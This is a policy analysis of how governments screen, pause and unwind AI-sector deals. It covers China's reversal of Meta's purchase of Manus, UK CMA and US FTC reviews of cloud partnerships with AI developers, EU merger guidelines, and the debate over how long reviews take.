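On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess the purchase of Manus. The ministry planned to check the deal against rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. In March, reports emerged that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country. A foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it, but Lianhe Zaobao later named two people affected, the co-founder Xiao Hong and the chief scientist Ji Yichao.

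China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the companies to unwind the deal on 27 April. O'Melveny describes the order as a single sentence with no explanation. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than any legal entity, apparently so that the move to Singapore would not matter. China had never before used its 2021 rules on foreign-investment security to undo a completed deal.

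O'Melveny also explains why the government probably chose those rules. Export controls and data law gave it no power to reverse a change of ownership. Merger law gave it that power, but the competition authority would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning after a long review. MarketBeat's *Meta's Manus Mess* casts doubt on whether the order was strictly binding on Meta and Manus, though Meta complied with it.

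By then Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out Manus's tools, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The founders sought $1 billion for a buyback, but Manus's main earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, reportedly paid Meta $2 billion for the shares. Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

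As part of the separation, Manus deleted data that some customers had created since the purchase, and told them to expect about two days without access to their accounts during the deletion. They could back up their data beforehand and restore it afterwards.

This case is only indirect evidence about pauses because the deal was unwound after it closed. Blocking the closing would have spared Meta the integration work and Manus's customers the deletion. But the earlier investors regained ownership about eight months after the sale, at close to the original price, which counts against the claim that a completed sale moves a company permanently.

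It is much harder to say whether the know-how came back. Meta owned Manus for five months before it cut the data links, and on the day Manus became independent it had not disclosed how the two companies would divide their intellectual property, according to 晓静's *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* (2026). There may also have been less know-how to lose than the order implied. *重启人生的Manus，能重启AI出海的游戏规则吗？* (2026), a DoNews column, notes that Ji openly acknowledged building Manus on open-source tools and other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. If so, most of the value lay in the product's design and the people who built it.

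### Effects on founders, investors and moves to Singapore

Manus recovered quickly. In October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. Benchmark was not among the investors named. Lianhe Zaobao reported that by December China had lifted the travel limits on both founders, and Manus still had more than 100 employees in Singapore. It was also developing a product for the Chinese market and recruiting in Beijing.

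Other Chinese founders now face tighter rules on money and travel. China's cabinet, the State Council, approved new regulations on outbound investment on 17 April, and they took effect on 1 July. The Manus order cannot have prompted them, because it came ten days after their approval, but the review that preceded the order may have. According to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, leading AI companies including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance will need government approval before accepting US investment.

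Officials have also extended the travel limits to well-known startup founders, and some executives' spouses and children need permission even for short trips abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). Bloomberg stressed that this was not a blanket ban. Separately, exit rules in force since 15 September let officials stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving, if the breach could harm China's industrial or technological security. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, warned that officials can keep such a ban secret from the person banned, who then has no realistic chance of challenging it in court (Aboluowang, *快逃！中共出境新规藏骇人之处*, 2026).

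The effect on moves to Singapore is less clear. Critics call the practice "Singapore washing". *China's 'Singapore Washing' at Heart of Nvidia Scandal* (Tatlow and Feng) describes this as registering there to obscure where a company's leaders and funding come from. The label fits Manus poorly, since the company moved its core staff and closed its Chinese operations. Singapore's government said in July that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns. In *China's new Jul 1 investment rules reshape firms' overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026), some entrepreneurs said the new rules only formalised geopolitical realities they already faced.

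Claims that the order has frightened off founders and investors are still predictions. Eight days after the order, O'Melveny expected longer reviews and a "chilling effect" on cross-border deals for companies with Chinese origins. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies saw the case as a sign that China would no longer tolerate companies getting around its rules, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026). Both forecasts are plausible, but a Singapore-based investor whom DoNews calls Ellen said that dollar funds were still backing Chinese startups with products for foreign markets, and that leading funds in Singapore and Australia were hiring Mandarin speakers to find more of them. Ellen makes a living from such investments and so has an incentive to sound confident.

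Even a clear fall in departures would be hard to attribute to the order. *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times commentary republished by CNA, argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to count relocations and foreign funding rounds before and after April 2026, and no such count seems to be public.

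### How the United States and Britain would treat a similar deal

Most filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, are voluntary. Companies that do not file risk having the committee review the deal years after closing. Only the president can forbid a deal, and courts cannot review that decision on its merits. Since *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a Chinese-owned company fought an order to sell its wind farms, the government has had to show the parties its unclassified evidence and let them respond.

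If an American startup did what Manus did and moved everything abroad before selling itself, the US committee might have no US business to review. Export controls would then be the main obstacle. China treated Manus as a Chinese project even though it was based in Singapore, which is probably further than the US committee could go.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also covers a wide range of deals. A buyer of any nationality, including a British one, must get approval before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work in Britain, and a deal without that approval is void. Ministers can call in other deals for review for up to five years after closing, or six months after they learn of them. They can also review purchases of assets such as intellectual property, and of foreign companies that supply British customers. The act could therefore still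 apply to a British startup that had moved to Singapore.

US outbound rules instead restrict American investment abroad. Since January 2025, they have banned US investment in Chinese companies that develop the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Investments in developers of smaller models, down to 10²³ operations, must be reported. Nobody reviews these deals in advance, so the rules can ban a deal or require a report on it, but they do not pause it.

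The US rules also exempt a purchase that buys out every Chinese owner and leaves the company no longer Chinese. Meta's promise of no continuing Chinese ownership matches that exemption, although the rules may not have covered Manus, because it relied on other companies' models. The two governments were in effect making opposite demands, since the US rules favoured ending Chinese ownership and China blocked a deal that did so.

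| System | Trigger | Time limit | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's foreign-investment security review | Foreign investment in a sensitive sector that may affect national security | 15 working days for screening, 30 for a general review, 60 for a special review, which officials can extend | None in the Manus order | None; the decision is final |
| CFIUS | Foreign control of a US business, or some smaller stakes in sensitive ones | 45 days, normally 45 more, then 15 for the president; no deadline for calling in an unreported deal | Unclassified evidence goes to the parties | Courts can review the procedure but not the president's decision |
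| US outbound rules | US investment in listed kinds of Chinese AI company | No review; a report is due within 30 days of closing | The rules define the banned deals in advance | Ordinary court challenge to a penalty or forced sale |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Stakes above 25% in listed sectors; call-in for other deals | 30 working days for screening, then 30 plus 45 for a full assessment | Published summary, without sensitive details | Judicial review, normally within 28 days |

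### Whether security review needs to be secret

Critics object that when a government gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from industrial policy. The Manus case fits either explanation. O'Melveny calls the timing, amid US-Chinese rivalry over AI, "hardly accidental". After the order, Chinese investors regained a fast-growing company, which then began hiring in Beijing, an outcome that serves industrial policy as much as security. But if Meta did get its $2 billion back, the order was not a way to seize the company cheaply.

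Governments that give reasons can still use security powers to bargain. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on security grounds in January 2025, although Japan is an ally. President Trump allowed it five months later, after Nippon promised to invest $11 billion and gave the government a special share with veto rights. Some of those terms may have protected national security, but the investment pledge looks much more like industrial policy.

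Defenders of secrecy argue that fully explaining a pause could expose intelligence sources or reveal to a rival which technologies a government considers vital. They add that governments need to act quickly because a buyer can start copying technology as soon as a deal closes.

The Manus case gives little support to the argument from speed. China took 109 days from announcing its review to issuing the order. The stages of a US foreign-investment review normally total at most 105 days, although talks before filing and repeated filings often make the process longer. Meta also owned Manus throughout China's review, so barring the deal from closing would have protected the technology better than an unexplained order four months later.

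The argument for secrecy is stronger, but it justifies withholding particular evidence, not all of the government's reasons. The United States shares its unclassified evidence, and Britain publishes a summary. British judges can also hear secret evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the interests of the excluded party. Judges defer heavily to ministers on security, so these safeguards will not expose every pretext, but they do commit the government to a reason that a court can examine.

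A stated reason can also let companies revise a deal to address the objection. After China blocked SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business because it included operations in China, the companies considered leaving those operations out, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Meta could not tell from the Manus order whether a narrower deal would have been acceptable.

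## The case for reviewing deals one at a time

Most competition authorities start from the principle that a government should say what is wrong with a deal before stopping it. They look for a theory of harm, which is a specific account of how the deal would weaken competition and who would be worse off. If they find none that fits, the deal goes ahead. If one seems to fit and waiting for proof would do lasting damage, an authority can sometimes freeze that one deal or practice with an interim order. Goodwin reports that the US agencies describe their approach as "law enforcement, not regulation".

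### Why the details of each deal matter

Two AI partnerships can look alike but carry very different risks. Anthropic gets money and compute from both Amazon and Google on non-exclusive terms, while OpenAI for years bought all its compute from Microsoft. A threat to withhold compute is much weaker against a developer that has a second supplier. A rule that stopped every partnership between a cloud company and a developer would block both kinds of deal regardless of this difference.

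Partnerships can also increase competition by giving developers scarce inputs and helping them bring models to market faster. Britain's CMA accepted this in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but warned that large companies can also use partnerships to "quash competitive threats". Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, told the East Anglian Daily Times that merger reviews were the right way to assess such complex arrangements.

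Reviewing deals separately also allows partial remedies. When the picture libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock agreed to merge, the US Justice Department cleared the deal unconditionally, in part because it saw AI image generators as real competitors. The CMA wanted Shutterstock's editorial business sold but let the rest of the deal go ahead.

A general pause adds little if review already works well. In the decision rule for such a pause, d is the chance that it stops a harmful deal that review would have missed, so d cannot exceed the share of harmful deals that review misses. With the rule's invented figures, a 12-month pause needs a d of about 0.43 to break even. If review already catches six harmful deals in ten, d can be at most 0.4, and even a pause that stopped all the others would narrowly fail. The pause could easily pass if review catches only two in ten, because d could then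 be as high as 0.8.

The AI cases decided so far show little about how well review catches harmful deals. Vaithyanathan counts eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all fell outside merger law, so they never had to decide whether those deals were harmful.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

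The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI was the longest of these reviews. British law recognises three levels of control over a company, from lowest to highest: material influence, de facto control (the power to determine the company's commercial policy without a majority of the votes) and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal when one company gains any of these levels of control over another, or moves from one level to the next.

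The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and on 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board. The CMA examined whether Microsoft had used the crisis to move from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. After reading the companies' internal documents, it concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events but not driven them. The old board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and the employees' threat to resign had also put heavy pressure on the board.

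The CMA then examined Microsoft's funding of OpenAI, its rights to OpenAI's technology and the compute it supplied. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no board seat and only the usual protections of a financial investor. OpenAI also had other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks.

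The evidence on technology was more mixed. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and some influence over how OpenAI sold its products. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration never happened, and the public version of the decision leaves out too much to show why. Microsoft replied with examples of OpenAI's independence, such as a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers.

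The CMA gave particular weight to the supply of compute. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply it had limited how OpenAI could sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, the companies replaced this exclusivity with a right of first refusal over new capacity. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity elsewhere, which made the Stargate project possible. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other businesses build on OpenAI's models. The CMA thought that Microsoft could still use compute to exert "a high degree of influence", but it cited the looser terms in particular when it decided on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

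OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. But in September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would affect Microsoft's rights, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power.

The CMA could have had a much easier case if it had investigated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI sooner. It believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA did not investigate then because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In February 2023, Microsoft briefed the CMA on its new agreement with OpenAI, which came with a $10 billion investment. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. By the end of 2023,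 it was too late to review the events of 2019, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into control.

For supporters of a general pause, this is probably the most useful fact in any of the AI reviews. The authority's legal test was broad enough to cover the partnership, but it lost the chance to apply the test because the partnership looked unimportant when it was new. Defenders of case-by-case review can answer that a longer time limit would solve the problem without stopping any deals. A pause written in 2019 is also very unlikely to have covered a $1 billion investment in a research company with hardly any products.

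The inquiry may have done some good anyway. *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed their partnership partly in response to it. The CMA attributes the new compute terms to OpenAI's growing demand, which is the simpler explanation. If the inquiry did contribute, it helped loosen an exclusive contract without any order, but it would also have given the companies a reason to loosen it just enough to avoid a merger review. Microsoft put more money into OpenAI while the inquiry was still open, so the inquiry did not act as a pause.

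The October 2025 restructuring ended Microsoft's right of first refusal, which weakened the source of influence that had worried the CMA most. Vaithyanathan objects that OpenAI's dependence "never resolved into independence" and merely turned into a shareholding and new contracts. Under the CMA's reasoning, Microsoft's new stake of about 27% would probably not have allowed a new review, because it indicated only material influence, which Microsoft already had.

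The CMA stressed that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It had identified several possible harms. Microsoft might have kept rival cloud companies and software makers from using OpenAI's models, or competing suppliers of AI computing might have lost a major customer. Because the CMA lacked jurisdiction, it did not have to decide whether these harms were likely.

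### Anthropic, Mistral and decisions outside Britain

The CMA's decisions on Anthropic depended on different facts. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) left open whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' market shares were too small for a review. It noted that Amazon's supply of compute and its right to consult with Anthropic's management could in principle contribute to such influence. The CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had argued that the two companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and that the CMA itself had identified more than 300 competitors in that field. That number is weak evidence of how many could compete with the best models. The sales test also uses figures from the previous financial year,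 so it suits an established company better than one that is growing very fast.

The CMA decided in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google, which Alphabet owns, had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no voting shares and no board seat. It had consultation rights, but other investors had similar ones, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Anthropic also seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. It used Amazon as its main cloud provider and sold its models through several channels. The CMA found plenty of contact between Google and Anthropic in their internal documents, but most of it was technical.

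The law firm Weil criticises how the CMA kept that case within its time limit. Newspapers had reported Google's investments in 2023, but the CMA did not send its first inquiry until June 2024, after the normal four months had passed. It relied on a side letter, most recently signed in August 2024, whose terms the companies had not published. On the CMA's reading, an unpublished side agreement can reopen a deal that everyone thought was safe from review. Weil also points out that four of the five British AI inquiries lasted between two and fifteen months and ended with the CMA finding that it had no jurisdiction. In March 2025 the British government said it would consult on making the tests for material influence and market share more predictable.

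Microsoft's ties to Mistral were much weaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, Microsoft's convertible loan could have given it a stake of less than 1%, with no board seat or special veto. The case mattered mainly because the CMA used it to explain when a contract alone could give material influence. A supply agreement might do so if it locked in a developer, for instance by requiring exclusivity or limiting how the developer could sell its technology.

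Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Microsoft did not have to report its partnership with OpenAI. German law can require companies to report an expensive deal even if the target has little revenue, but only if the target has substantial activities in Germany. LexBlog reports that the authority found OpenAI had no such activities before 2023. The authority would have to re-examine the partnership if Microsoft's influence grew. In 2026 Brazil's authority decided that its merger rules did not cover Microsoft's deal with Mistral, Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI or Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai.

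### What the FTC learned about three partnerships

The FTC used a different power, section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to hand over information for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. A year later it published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the information they provided. By then, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion, according to press reports and company statements.

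FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights. Some also had consultation rights or preferential treatment, though these varied by partnership. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, which staff called circular spending. For instance, under a contract reported in 2023, Anthropic had to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount Amazon had said it would invest in Anthropic.

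The partnerships also gave the cloud companies, which were building AI models of their own, details of the developers' finances, customer use and future chip needs that other competitors could not get. One cloud company called this a "multi-year crystal ball", the FTC noted in a summary of the study. According to another document, a partnership would help the company learn the "art" of refining models sooner than if it waited for its own models to mature.

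Staff named three effects to watch. Cloud companies might limit the compute available to other developers, developers might find it too costly to change suppliers, and cloud companies might use confidential information to compete with their own partners. Some documents suggested that compute was already scarce. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Staff did not know whether the shortage had eased since.

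Two Republican commissioners objected to this part of the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, called it speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The criticism is partly fair, because staff had heard only from the five companies and acknowledged that they had not analysed the effects on competition. But Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman later that month, voted to publish the report and shared its basic concern. He wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of large technology companies, and that the FTC had to stop them from protecting that dominance by controlling AI innovators.

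The study strengthens the case for reviewing terms one by one, because many of the terms that might do harm, such as exclusivity and access to confidential data, varied between partnerships or could be changed separately. It also shows a practical weakness of this approach, since much of this information was not public. An authority that learns the terms years after the investment will often be too late to use its merger powers.

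### Influence without control

Vaithyanathan's main objection is that merger law focuses on the moment when one company gains control of another, and so misses influence that builds up through stakes and contracts. A developer may keep the right to make its own decisions but still avoid any that would upset its chip supplier. Vaithyanathan adds that companies know exactly where the legal boundary lies and that their advisers can design deals to stay within it.

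Defenders of the current tests reply that a broader one would also apply to ordinary investment. Venture capital funds often want board seats and vetoes, banks attach conditions to loans, and cloud companies offer cheap computing in return for a long contract. All of these arrangements give outsiders influence over a young company. Vaithyanathan accepts that this is a real drawback and that regulators would need new kinds of evidence to tell harmful dependence from normal finance.

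Britain's material-influence test is already one of the broadest. *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, warns that so many companies depend on a supplier in some way that the CMA can only ever investigate a handful of them under this test. Two companies with similar contracts could then get very different treatment.

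A narrower rule might avoid much of this. It could apply only to large compute suppliers that also invest in the developers they supply and build competing models. That would cover Microsoft, Amazon and Google but leave out most investors. Requiring companies to report the terms of such deals would give authorities the facts in time to act, without delaying investment. A reporting requirement would do less to address the combined effect of many partnerships, since someone would still have to decide which one went too far.

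### The European Union's new merger guidelines

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 address part of the problem. Their biggest change for large technology companies would let the Commission object to a deal solely because it entrenches a dominant position, meaning that it makes the position harder for competitors to challenge. The Commission would not have to show that the merged company would shut out rivals. It could therefore object to a cloud company buying a leading AI developer even if the two had never competed.

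The EU's General Court has since supported a similar theory. On 9 September 2026 it upheld the Commission's 2023 ban on the travel company Booking's purchase of eTraveli, a Swedish flight agency. Schrepel (2026) explains in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* that the two companies barely overlapped, since Booking had 60% to 70% of the European market for online hotel agencies and eTraveli mainly sold flights. The court accepted that adding even "a few tenths of a per cent" to a share that large could be unlawful if it helped to keep a weak market as it was. Booking could still appeal when Schrepel wrote.

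The draft guidelines warn about minority stakes, including those of large investors that own shares in several competitors. This warning has limited effect because the guidelines only explain how the Commission should judge mergers it already has the power to review, and a stake without control does not give it that power. Google's stake in Anthropic, for example, could count against either company in a later merger, but the Commission could not use the guidelines to review the stake by itself.

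The draft includes an "innovation shield" for purchases of startups. The Commission would in principle not object when a company bought a small research-driven business, provided the buyer was neither the largest company in the market nor a "gatekeeper". Gatekeepers are large platforms subject to special rules under the EU's Digital Markets Act, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. A smaller AI developer could buy a startup with some confidence that the Commission wouldn't object, while the biggest platforms would still face an ordinary review. Companies could also present a "theory of benefit" explaining how their deal would lead to better products or more investment.

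The public consultation closed on 26 June 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of the year. Goodwin expects the new approach to affect cases before then.

### Nvidia, Run:ai and the power to call in small deals

An authority can act on a good theory of harm only if it has the power to review the deal. The Commission used to accept requests from EU countries to review deals that fell below every national threshold, but the EU's highest court ruled this unlawful in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina. Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes how the Commission then encouraged countries with their own call-in powers to use them and refer the cases to it. Italy did so with Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai.

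The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions and, according to EU Reporter, found no competition concerns. Nvidia sued anyway. According to EUR-Lex's summary, it argues that Italy's call-in powers are "loosely defined" and that using them after the fact evades the Illumina ruling. At the March 2026 hearing, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

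A win for Nvidia would close the Commission's main route to reviewing deals for startups with little revenue, at least until lawmakers opened another. A loss would leave companies with more uncertainty, because authorities review small deals selectively and nobody can be quite sure in advance which ones they will pick. MLex reported that nine EU countries already had national powers to review such deals and 12 more were due to follow, which one speaker at a Brussels conference called "a huge headache".

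### The interim order on WhatsApp

The Commission's order against Meta on 9 June 2026 is the best counterexample to critics' claim that case-by-case enforcement comes too late. In October 2025 Meta had announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from its WhatsApp service for businesses. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant the only one on the platform. In March Meta let competitors back in for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as the ban.

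The order requires Meta to restore free access until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission had used this power only once in the previous two decades, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. It argued that it had to act urgently because competition in fast-moving markets can disappear long before a final decision. Italy, Brazil and Türkiye also ordered Meta to suspend or change its terms while they investigated.

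The order is close to what defenders of targeted action want. It covers one company and one practice, rests on a stated theory of harm and has an end date. It came almost five months after the ban began, but a full investigation would have taken much longer.

The Commission's action against Meta is a less convincing model for partnerships. The Commission acted under the rules against abuse of a dominant position, so it needed preliminary evidence that Meta was dominant and had done something harmful. An order of this kind might work against a cloud company that used its position to cut off competing developers. But if a developer quietly dropped a project to avoid annoying its main supplier, an authority would have no obvious conduct to stop.

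### Google's AI stakes and the search case

US prosecutors briefly tried a broader approach and abandoned it. After a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected in February 2025 that losing Google as an investor would help OpenAI and Microsoft. A month later the department dropped the request, saying it had received evidence that a ban on Google's AI investments could have unintended consequences. It asked instead for advance notice of new investments.

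Anthropic had its own money at stake, so its objection deserves some caution. The department had no such interest and had good reason to want strong remedies, so its change of mind is better evidence. A measure that seemed sensible for a dominant company's AI investments in general turned out to threaten a developer that competed with that company.

Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 remedies targeted contract terms. Google may not sign exclusive agreements that make its products the default, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors. The ban also covers its Gemini AI app, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to shut out other companies' assistants. Google can still pay for default placement, but Mehta later limited those contracts to one year, which gives competitors a chance to bid each year.

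The government filed the case in October 2020 and won these limits nearly five years later. Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law, and the government has appealed Mehta's refusal to break up the company. Goodwin did not expect the appeals court to hear arguments before late 2026.

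## The case for faster clearance, and what delay costs

Business groups, some legal scholars and the current leadership of the US Justice Department worry more about the harmless deals that merger review holds up than about the harmful ones it lets through, which campaigners complain about. They want authorities to clear most deals quickly and to treat delay itself as a harm. On this view, a general pause is the worst option because it would delay every deal it covered in order to stop a few harmful ones.

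### Harmless deals and wrongly blocked ones

Companies reported 2,006 deals to the US agencies in the 2025 fiscal year (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). The agencies issued 41 second requests that year, about 2% of the deals, according to *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a report by Akin Gump, a law firm that advises merging companies. Most of the other deals could close within about 30 days. A year-long pause would make every deal it covered wait about as long as the most heavily investigated ones do now. The 2% figure is weaker evidence that AI deals are harmless, because many AI partnerships go unreported.

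Even in-depth investigations rarely stop a deal. Akin Gump classified 16 investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, and in 14 of them the federal agencies let the deal close. But seven of those 14 ended in settlements, so the agencies had found something they wanted to fix.

A figure from the third quarter of 2025 better supports the case for faster clearance. Merger investigations that ended without government action took 14.6 months on average, longer than those that led to enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement*.

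Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the scholarly case in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He compares regulators who investigate young AI markets to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He sees AI partnerships as a division of labour in which developers supply the expertise and cloud companies supply the money and compute. Venture capital funds may not want to risk billions on an unproven model, and a company without revenue can hardly sell shares to the public, so a cloud company's investment may be a developer's only way into the market. If an authority blocks that investment, the likely result is one fewer developer, with the work moving inside large companies that can pay for it themselves.

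Barnett says critics must show that a developer could realistically have entered the market just as fast some other way. Otherwise they commit what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy" of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one. This is a fair demand, but Barnett's premise about funding fits 2019 better than later years, since by late 2024 OpenAI was raising billions from a broad group of investors.

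Officials also hear far more about mergers they wrongly allowed than about those they wrongly blocked, which may make them too strict. Customers who pay more after a merger can complain, but nobody misses a product that the two companies would have built if they had been allowed to merge. The same problem can make officials too lenient, though, since nobody misses the product of a startup that never launched because a cloud company would not sell it compute.

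Barnett accepts that a company can sometimes use its strength in one market to shut rivals out of another, and cites the US case over Microsoft's treatment of the browser maker Netscape. But he wants evidence of harm before an authority acts, partly because the leading company in a technology market can change quickly. Nokia's Symbian system fell from 37% of the mobile market in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014, after Google released Android. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of permanent dominance, but a small competitor might not survive the five years that such a change can take.

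### AI's speed and the competition from abroad

ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) makes the industry's argument. ACT, also known as The App Association, presents itself as a voice for small software companies, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple. Apple has a direct interest in quick clearance. Barnett counts 13 AI companies that Apple bought between July 2019 and December 2025, more than any other large technology company on his list bought. The paper also relies on a study published by the CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

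ACT argues that competitors can overtake the best AI products within months. A startup that gets compute, data or access to customers a year late may find its product already obsolete, so a delay can eliminate a deal's benefits. ACT wants Congress to set deadlines for second requests and the agencies to weigh the harm from delay before they extend a review.

The paper's examples only modestly support this argument. ACT lists several AI purchases it considers good for competition, such as AMD's purchase of ZT Systems, which helped AMD compete with Nvidia in selling complete AI computing systems. But that deal went through under the system ACT calls too slow. ACT's main examples of harm come from biotechnology, business travel and insurance software. It blames regulators for the troubles of Grail, a cancer-testing company that Illumina had to sell, but the troubles it lists include a failed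 clinical trial, which a merger authority can hardly have caused.

ACT also warns that other countries are competing to clear deals faster. Saudi Arabia's reviews took about five days on average in 2025, and China clears 98% of the cases in its simplified procedure in about 11 working days. These figures cover routine deals, so the fair comparison is the 30-day US wait, not a second request. ACT says that complex cases in China can face extreme delays.

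Both companies can continue their own research while a deal is paused, so the delay helps a foreign rival only to the extent that the deal would have sped up that research. Quick clearance in one country also can't settle a deal that another country objects to. ACT describes Singapore's voluntary system as "permissive" and gives Meta's purchase of Manus as an example, but China later undid that purchase.

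### How long in-depth reviews take

The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) put the average length of significant US merger investigations at 12.3 months in 2025, the longest average in its 15 years of records. The average between 2011 and 2016 was 8.1 months. Many of the investigations that ended in 2025 had begun under the Biden administration, including one into a deal between the aerospace companies Safran and RTX that lasted more than 23 months.

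The average length of an investigation fell to 10.8 months in the first quarter of 2026, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Antitrust*, who links the drop to the FTC chairman's promise to "get the hell out of the way" of unproblematic deals. It fell further in the second quarter, to 9.2 months, bringing the half-year average to 9.9 months, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). The half-year average covers only nine investigations, so one or two long ones could reverse the trend.

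Akin Gump's average for the same half-year was lower, at 9.1 months, because it also counts investigations that ended without a public statement from the agencies. It finds these by searching company announcements, securities filings and court papers, and they took 8.2 months on average. Dechert's 16 cases in 2025 all had an announced result: eight settlements, five lawsuits, two closing statements and one abandoned deal. For investigations with an announced result, Akin Gump's average in the first half of 2026 was 9.9 months, the same as Dechert's.

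The companies themselves account for some of this time. Dechert measures from the announcement of the deal, so its averages include the weeks companies spend preparing the filing and the months they spend answering a second request. Dechert advises companies to allow about 10 months for a significant investigation, and another 6 to 12 months if they want to be able to fight the government in court.

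Europe's experience suggests that ACT's proposed US deadlines might simply move the wait to an earlier stage. In 2025, deals that the European Commission cleared with conditions in its first phase took 11.9 months on average, although the law allows that phase only 35 working days. Companies spent about 10 months in talks with the Commission before they formally filed.

Extra time can also save a deal. The CMA provisionally found in November 2024 that American Express Global Business Travel's purchase of its competitor CWT would harm competition. It then considered more evidence, decided that CWT was a weaker competitor than it had thought, and cleared the deal in March 2025. If the CMA had faced a strict deadline in November, it might well have blocked the deal, though ACT cites the case as an example of needless delay.

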